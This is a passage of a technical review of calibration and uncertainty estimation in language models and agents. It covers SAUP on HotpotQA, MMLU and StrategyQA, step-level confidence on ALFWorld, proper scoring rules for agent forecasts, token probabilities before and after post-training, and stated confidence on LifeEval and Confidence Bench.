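Zhao and colleagues tested ReAct agents based on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, ten from each subject in MMLU, and 229 from StrategyQA. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling wrong final answers from right ones. "Best single step" is the highest result among five existing methods, which include token probability, semantic entropy and asking the model whether its answer is true. Two of these methods could not run on GPT-4o.

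| Test | Model | Best single step | All steps, equal weights | Later steps weighted more | Distances as weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.726 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.669 |
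| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.809 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.809 |

The learned version beat the best single-step method in every row, by widely varying margins. AUROC rose from 0.599 to 0.787 on StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.772 to 0.778 on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, where the learned weights did slightly worse than equal weights.

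Much of the improvement came from the distances, a second model's measure of whether the agent was still on the subject. Combining all steps with equal weights raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 over the nine rows, compared with length-normalised entropy, a similar score from a single step. The learned weights added another 0.15 on StrategyQA and 0.03 on the other two tests. On StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, equal weights did no better than the best single-step method, so the model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors there, even when combined over the whole run.

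These AUROC values are also compatible with many confident errors. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Checking a random fifth of the answers would find 20% of the errors. Checking the least certain fifth would find 24% at an AUROC of 0.55 (about what Llama 3 8B achieved on MMLU with single-step scores), 27% at 0.599 and 44% at 0.787. Even at 0.809, the highest value in the table, more than half of the errors would be among the unchecked answers. Zhao and colleagues report neither the agents' accuracy nor the share of errors at each level of uncertainty, so the real shares could differ.

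The StrategyQA test is small, with only 229 answers. If a third of them were wrong, an AUROC near 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. The largest gains are well beyond that, but many differences between the versions of SAUP are not. The learned weights had the highest AUROC in seven of the nine rows, but in six of those seven they led the next-best version by 0.01 or less.

The learned version also needs people to label how far each run has strayed, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is costly and prone to error. They don't say whether the labelers knew which runs had ended in a wrong answer. That knowledge could have influenced the labels and made the score look better than it is. Such bias can't explain most of the StrategyQA gain, though, because the version that used the plain distances needed no hand labels and did nearly as well or better.

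### Confidence at the first error

SAUP scores whole runs, so its results don't show whether an agent is unsure at the step where it goes wrong. Lin and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, with two small open models and a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal from any position. They counted a step as an error if it made that plan longer.

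| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| Runs with at least one error | 201 | 258 |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average stated confidence in that step | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Remaining plan later returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
| Run still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

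Neither model seems to have been unusually doubtful at its first error. Over the first ten steps, Qwen's average confidence in its actions was 0.225 below its accuracy on them, so that average was at most 0.775, which is lower than its confidence at the first error. Llama was right on about 96% of steps, and its average confidence early in a run was about 0.85, practically the same as at its first error. The comparison is rough because these averages cover different sets of steps, but it is no evidence that a threshold on stated confidence would catch the first mistake.

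Both models were therefore underconfident about their steps in general but confident in their first errors. This was possible because errors were rare, so average confidence could still be lower than accuracy. The agents usually repaired the damage from their first error, but few of those runs succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used on the repair.

They also asked the agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these forecasts with a simple statistical model that knew only the step number, and with the product of the agent's confidence in each step so far. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success:

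| Test and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the stated forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was no longer reliable after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. When they repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step number was no help in ranking runs, at 0.495, and the model's forecasts were clearly better. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better than the forecasts did. Successful runs there end early and failing runs continue towards the limit, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail.

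Llama's 0.293 is far worse than chance, so its stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. This is probably partly because its forecasts rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to over 0.8 in the last ten, and most of the late steps came from failing runs. The step count would have predicted the outcome better than the forecasts did.

Run length could also partly explain SAUP's success. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the agent was right in 77% of runs that took three steps but in only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the limit of six. Inquiry drift may well grow as a run gets longer. If so, SAUP would give higher uncertainty scores to long runs, which are likely to fail anyway. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare SAUP with the number of steps, and Lin and colleagues didn't test SAUP, so the size of this effect is unknown.

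### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

Even if an agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step, multiplying those values gives its chance of completing a task only if errors at different steps are independent. Suppose a task has two steps, both must be right for it to succeed, and each is right in 80 runs out of 100. If the same 20 runs fail at both steps, 80 runs succeed. If no run fails at both steps, 40 runs fail and 60 succeed. If the errors are independent, 64 succeed. A confidence of 80% at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, but the product, 64%, matches the success rate only in the third.

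Lin and colleagues write the general relation for two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ as

$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between success at the two steps. When both rates are 80%, the result is 0.64 + 0.16ρ. For these two steps, ρ can range from −0.25 to 1, which gives the limits of 60% and 80%.

On ALFWorld, errors tended to occur together. Multiplying Qwen's accuracy at each of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would reach that point without an error, but 62% did. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. This is partly because some tasks are harder than others, but a small positive link between errors remained when Lin and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same task. The link was stronger when they used stricter definitions of a correct step.

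Overconfidence at individual steps can push the product in the other direction, and by much more. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. On chains of arithmetic word problems answered in one conversation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 84%, but the model completed 42% of chains, so the forecast was 42 percentage points too high. The product of the actual accuracies was 37%. Overconfidence in the separate answers therefore added about 47 points to the forecast error, and correlation between errors offset about five of those points.

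The multiplication is also valid only if an agent can't recover from a failed step. An agent that repeats a failed search may still succeed, so its chance of finishing the task would depend on more than confidence in each step, even if researchers knew how the errors were linked. A forecast of final success avoids this problem because researchers can compare it directly with the run's outcome.

### How to judge a forecast that changes

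Lin and colleagues propose a measure for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It is calculated like ECE, but each item is a forecast made at one step, and the outcome is whether the whole run succeeded. A long run therefore counts once for each of its forecasts.

For the HotpotQA runs with Qwen2.5-32B, TC-ECE was 0.125, but that average combined large errors in opposite directions. At the first step, the agent gave itself a 49% chance of success on average, and 66% of runs succeeded. At the third step the figures were 84% and 68%, and at the sixth they were 45% and 13%. Recalibrating all the forecasts together reduced TC-ECE to 0.028 but widened the gap at the sixth step from 32 to 41 percentage points. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size and direction of the gap at each step. The forecasts became more overconfident late in the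 run in all four combinations of model and test, including the one with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue for a different kind of measure. A strictly proper scoring rule is one that rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does. They apply such a rule at every step and take a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

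Here *F*ₜ is the forecast at step *t*, *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, *S* is the scoring rule, and the weights *w*ₜ are positive numbers fixed in advance. Raghu and colleagues usually give early steps more weight, because a bad forecast there can affect more of the run.

Averaging an agent's forecasts before scoring them can reward it for misreporting. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% at the first step and 80% at the second. Honest forecasts average 65%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.183. If the agent claims 100% at the second step, the average is 75%, closer to the true 80%, and the expected score improves to 0.163. Scoring each forecast separately and then averaging the scores removes this incentive.

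Raghu and colleagues tested their measure with Gemma 4 31B on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model's stated confidence was mostly 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibrating these values changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the logarithmic version of their score by 5.67. That version takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 95% forecast of success scores −3.0 if the run fails, and a 100% forecast would score minus infinity if the penalty had no cap. The exact size of the improvement therefore depends on the cap.

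After recalibration, stated confidence scored only 0.008 better than a constant forecast equal to the average success rate. Recalibration had removed the exaggeration, but the resulting forecasts contained hardly any information about which runs would succeed. AUROC does not measure how bad the original probabilities were, and without the constant forecast for comparison, the log score might have made the recalibrated forecasts look like a great advance.

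Evaluations can also miss failures by leaving out runs that never finish. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues analysed reached the step limit before they had an outcome. These runs averaged 30 steps, while completed runs averaged about 10. The agent's average stated confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, so it was almost no help in predicting which runs would reach the limit.

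## Token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, before and after chat training

A model's confidence is easier to check on a multiple-choice question than over an agent's run of many decisions, because the question involves only one. The model can answer with a single letter, and the probability it assigns to that letter is its confidence in the answer. Researchers can also use these questions to compare a model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant or a reasoner.

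### Why predicting text favours calibration

In the first stage, pretraining, a model processes large amounts of text and predicts each token from those before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Suppose that in some kind of context a certain token comes next with frequency *q*, and the model gives it probability *p*. The average loss from predicting whether that token comes next is

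$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest when the model's probability, *p*, matches the true frequency in the text, *q*. The slope of the loss curve is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For example, if the true frequency is 60%, a probability of 70% gives an average loss of 0.696, and a probability of 60% gives 0.673.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from tokens to whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on the whole group. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, with only a partial proof, that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to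 learn if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. Lettered options make this simple, because the answer is the next token.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains a shorter version of the argument. If a model too often or too rarely produces outputs whose probability exceeds some threshold, then multiplying the probabilities of all those outputs by some common factor other than 1 would lower the loss, so training had not yet reached a minimum. This argument covers only a single threshold, so its conclusion is weaker than a low ECE.

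Neither argument shows that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model that is equally confident on every question can still be calibrated. Pretraining rewards a model for moving probability towards right answers, but how much it moves depends on what the model learns.

### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models (pretrained only) with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including hard logic questions, as long as the prompt labeled the answer options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions.

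OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, before and after post-training. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but not after. Both versions had about the same average accuracy on the report's multiple-choice exams, so post-training seems to have changed the probabilities more than the answers. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so the report doesn't show which step caused the mismatch.

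### Why post-training can break the match

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to get a higher reward, for example 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that on a certain kind of two-option question, the better-looking option is right 60% of the time. A model that picks it with probability *p* gets an average reward of 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 100%, although the option is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far each update can move the model, which slows this process, and some researchers have tried rewards that take confidence into account.

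Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar effect by another route. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, and *r* is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before this training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If the same answer is always the preferred one in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, and the formula does not tie the probabilities to how often answers are right.

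Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, uses the same loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small model, on open-ended questions. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Fourteen chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) ran the broadest test of chat models on multiple-choice questions in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 14 models 21,407 questions from five tests, each question in two phrasings, and told the models to reply with only a letter. They measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose. They counted the 0.3% of responses with no recognizable answer as wrong, with zero confidence.

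They then tested whether wrong answers had lower probabilities than right ones, separately for each combination of model, test and phrasing. They used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether AUROC differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Because they ran more than 200 such tests, they counted a result as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.0001.

The table lists the models by accuracy. The last two columns give scores out of 100 when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and declining to answer earns 0.

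| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Significant tests out of 10 | Score, always answering | Score, declining when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 10 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 10 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 10 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 10 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 10 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 9 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
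| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 10 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 10 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 10 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 10 | −43.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 6 | −59.9 | −2.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 7 | −67.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 6 | −78.5 | −6.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |

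Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 (*p* = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues conclude that calibration doesn't improve as models become more capable. But with only 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.67 and 0.36, so calibration could still improve moderately with accuracy.

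The probabilities nonetheless predicted correctness. For the ten most accurate models, 99 of the 100 tests were significant, compared with 20 of 40 for the other four. With thousands of questions, even a weak signal can be statistically significant. SOLAR 10.7B's results were significant in nine tests, with an average AUROC of only 0.60. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.72 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what ambiguous pronouns refer to.

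### Why the signal was stronger in accurate models

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Plaut and colleagues don't explain why, but lucky guesses are probably part of the reason. Suppose a model has learned the answers to some questions and gives those with high confidence. On the rest it guesses among four options with low confidence, and a quarter of its guesses are right. These lucky answers have the same low confidence as the wrong ones, which lowers AUROC towards 0.5.

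At Falcon 7B's accuracy of 29.1%, about 81% of the right answers would be lucky guesses and AUROC would be 0.59. At GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy of 86.6%, only 5% would be lucky and AUROC would be 0.97. The measured AUROCs are lower, at 0.52 and 0.86, which is to be expected if models are also highly confident in some wrong answers. Luck can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3 8B had a higher AUROC than Mixtral 8x7B despite being ten percentage points less accurate. Differences in post-training may explain some of the exceptions.

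### What declining to answer gained

If a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 67% for a penalty of 2. A calibrated model could use those figures as confidence thresholds. For these overconfident models, Plaut and colleagues instead chose the threshold that scored best on 20 random questions with known answers. This worked almost as well as choosing it on half of the whole set.

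With a penalty of 1, the gains for accurate models were small. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 73.3 to 73.6, and Llama 3 70B stayed at 56.8. A penalty of 2 made declining more valuable, and every model improved. The weakest models' gains are little evidence about their confidence, because never answering scores 0 and they could improve just by declining more often. Five of the 14 models still scored below 0, so declining every question would have been better. The other nine beat both always answering and never answering by 5 to 25 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most because it made many errors and its confidence predicted them fairly well.

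### DeepSeek-V3.2

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, ran a similar comparison with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The model answered 60.7% correctly at the first attempt. The probability it gave its top option averaged 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options, averaged 0.844 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones. Ten equally likely options would give 2.303 nats.

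Sun flagged an answer as uncertain if its entropy was too high or its top probability was too low. Sun repeated the experiment with three other models. The published counts and accuracies show the share of errors among the flagged questions. If the flag were useless, that share would equal the share of questions flagged.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions flagged | Errors among the flagged questions |
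|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 61% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 76.0% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.4% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.4% | 65% | 78% |

Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors were on questions where it was unsure, but it was unsure on most questions. The error rate was 57% among these flagged answers and 11% among the 4,685 confident answers, which still included about 510 errors. The flag was most useful for the reasoning version, where a fifth of the questions accounted for three fifths of the errors. For Qwen3 30B, it was only slightly better than random selection.

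These scores, however, are probably not the model's token probabilities. For right answers, the average entropy equals the average negative logarithm of the top probability to six decimal places. That can happen only if the entropy was computed wrongly or if, on every question, the probability is split equally among a few options and the others get zero. Real token probabilities almost never split equally. Sun also tried 16 pairs of thresholds, which produced only three different flag rates. This is consistent with a score that takes few values, such as one half and one third.

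DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14% on history and 16% on law on its first attempts, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, but 75% and 66% after a second request on the flagged questions. Some answers may have been flagged because the first prompt or the scoring program handled them badly. The clear gap between right and wrong answers agrees with the earlier results, but it is weak evidence of how much token probabilities have improved.

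### Three kinds of training on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the effects of different kinds of training. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. All three copies were trained on questions from the training portions of the same benchmarks.

The table averages results over the four tests with fixed options, which covered yes-or-no questions, common sense, news categories and sentence completion. The last column gives the share of all errors that fell in the least confident fifth of answers, calculated from the accuracy that Xie and colleagues report for each tenth of the answers.

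| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Errors in the least confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.0% | 0.795 | 0.165 | 51% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.7% | 0.857 | 0.022 | 66% |
| GRPO | 85.5% | 0.778 | 0.139 | 52% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 0.791 | 0.120 | 60% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034 and improved ranking (AUROC) from 0.806 to 0.879 over all seven tests, including three in which the model judged its own open answers.

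Xie and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. ECE fell under both methods, which they attribute to the rise in accuracy. Over all seven tests, AUROC was practically unchanged under GRPO, at 0.809, and fell to 0.785 under DPO. Most of the drop under DPO came from one test, in which the model judged its own solutions to arithmetic problems. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows what more of it does to an overconfident model, not how a calibrated base model changes.

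The model trained with supervised fine-tuning might be less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, because it was trained on questions from the same benchmarks used to test it. The GRPO and DPO models had the same advantage, so comparing the three methods with each other is fairer than comparing them with the starting model.

Post-training also does not always make a model overconfident. Xie and colleagues tested four other chat models without further training. On the four tests with fixed options, GLM-4 9B had an average ECE of 0.041, compared with 0.254 for Gemma 3 4B.

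How well the probabilities track correctness also depends on how researchers calculate them. Xie and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the valid options, which removes the effect of probability given to irrelevant tokens. On the yes-or-no questions, this raised Gemma 3 4B's AUROC from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.788. Plaut and colleagues did not divide the probabilities this way, so they may have understated how well confidence tracked correctness in some of their models.

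### Repairing the numbers by rescaling

The starting version of Qwen3-4B was badly calibrated but still ranked its answers well. When Xie and colleagues sorted its sentence-completion answers into ten equal groups by confidence, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the top eight groups. Accuracy rose from 65% in the lowest of those eight to 97% in the highest, even though their average confidences differed only beyond the third decimal place.

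Rescaling spreads such scores out again. A common method, temperature scaling, raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and divides by the total:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%, and 90% to 71%. Kadavath and colleagues found that this one temperature largely corrected a chat model's calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

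When each question has two options, temperature scaling never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, it still preserves the model's choice on each question, and so its accuracy, but it can occasionally change the ranking across questions. Suppose the model puts 58% and 42% on two options in question A and almost nothing on the others, while in question B it puts 60% on one option and 13.3% on each of three others. At a temperature of 2.5, the top probability falls to 53% for A and 38% for B, so B now ranks below A. To keep the ranking exactly, one can apply an increasing function to the confidence score itself, as Grimbly did with the African-language tests.

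Thresholds are easier to choose when confidence scores are well spread out. Xie and colleagues had models look up information on trivia questions when their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because few of its scores lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%.

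### What these tests leave out

On an open question, the probability of one answer is split among its possible wordings. If a model gives 30% each to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", it is 90% sure of the answer, but no single response has a probability above 30%. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues expected poor calibration whenever a model wasn't shown the options before answering.

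A list of options also lets the model compare candidates and pick the best one without recognizing whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely. Open-ended questions are harder in this respect, because the right answer may never be among the candidates a model considers.

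Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on open questions by sampling 50 answers to each, grouping them by meaning, and measuring how often they agreed. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. Many chat models were overconfident. The link between pretraining and calibration therefore extends beyond multiple-choice questions, but researchers had to measure it by agreement among answers instead of the probability of one response.

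Reasoning before answering weakened the link between confidence and correctness even in base models. On grade-school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted, so they were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that their theory requires a model to be able to predict its answer before it starts writing, which a model that works through a problem usually can't do. Plaut and colleagues told their models to give no explanation, so their results don't show how well token probabilities work when a model reasons first, as many current models do.

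## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

When a model reasons before it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of its final letter is a poor measure of how likely the answer is to be correct. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the model will write "C" with a probability near 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and moved their analysis of token probabilities to an appendix. Asking the model how sure it is avoids the problem. For the three models with usable token probabilities, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than those probabilities.

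### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses in advance so that they could not simply pick the most striking results afterwards. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, such as GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and they classed the other six as chat models. On most multiple-choice questions, a model reasoned briefly, chose an answer and gave every option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the prompt, the researchers asked for "an honest reflection" of how likely the answer was to be right.

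The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the published results by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, so the reported averages may cover a narrower selection, but the gap is nine points either way. It varied widely between the sets of questions:

| Questions | Average accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading passages | 94% | 82% | −12 |
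| School science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Guessing age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Judging a given answer (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| Law-school logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 |

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models solved about 96% of the puzzles and stated 94% confidence. The other seven solved 37% of the same puzzles but stated 78% confidence, so only the second group was badly overconfident. This comparison covers only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed some of the doubt the models had expressed.

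### LifeEval

Comparing different sets of questions can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. It gives the model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, with wider margins making the question easier.

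The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, given sex *s* and minimum age *a*, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the chance that a person who has reached age *i* dies at that age, and the product is the chance of living to age *i*. Suppose 3% of a group die at each age from 75 to 85. A guess of 80 then has a 33% chance of being within five years and a 9% chance of being within one year. LifeEval gives the correct probability for each answer, whereas on an ordinary test an answer is either right or wrong, so researchers must group many answers to check a stated 33%.

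At the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when people show it. Here it can't come from sorting questions by how well the models did, because the margin sets the difficulty in advance.

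The next table shows results for seven models. The slope measures how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. It is near 0 if confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and near 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Model | True probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Slope | Answers that used life-table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 72% |
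| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 53% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 50% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 64% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0% |

The models guessed almost equally well, close to the best possible average of 56.8%, so they differed almost entirely in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence however narrow the margin was. The first five models in the table, four of them reasoning models, adjusted their confidence to the margin much better. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. Reasoning models also gave finer-grained estimates, stating a multiple of 5% in 61% of their answers, compared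 with 91% for chat models.

Some models may have recalled the life tables from training. The last column of the table shows how often another model, Claude Sonnet 4, found strong signs of this in the written reasoning. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. It can't explain why the two Claude Sonnet models did well, because their reasoning hardly ever showed such signs.

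The correlation of 0.94 is limited evidence that models know when they are wrong, because each question states the margin. A model can lower its confidence for a one-year margin without being able to tell when its own answers are wrong. LifeEval therefore tests whether confidence responds to visible difficulty, which is easier than detecting a mistake.

### Fifteen newer models and a misleading baseline

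ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions involved exact arithmetic, a quarter were spatial puzzles, and a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

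The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse than this, although all five answered more than half of the questions correctly. The comparison is harsh because random guessers can get a good Brier score by always reporting low confidence, since they are usually wrong. It is much harder to predict which answers will be correct when a model is right 60% of the time. A fairer baseline is a forecaster who reports the model's average accuracy, *a*, on every question. That forecaster's score is *a*(1 − *a*), shown in the last column.

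| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
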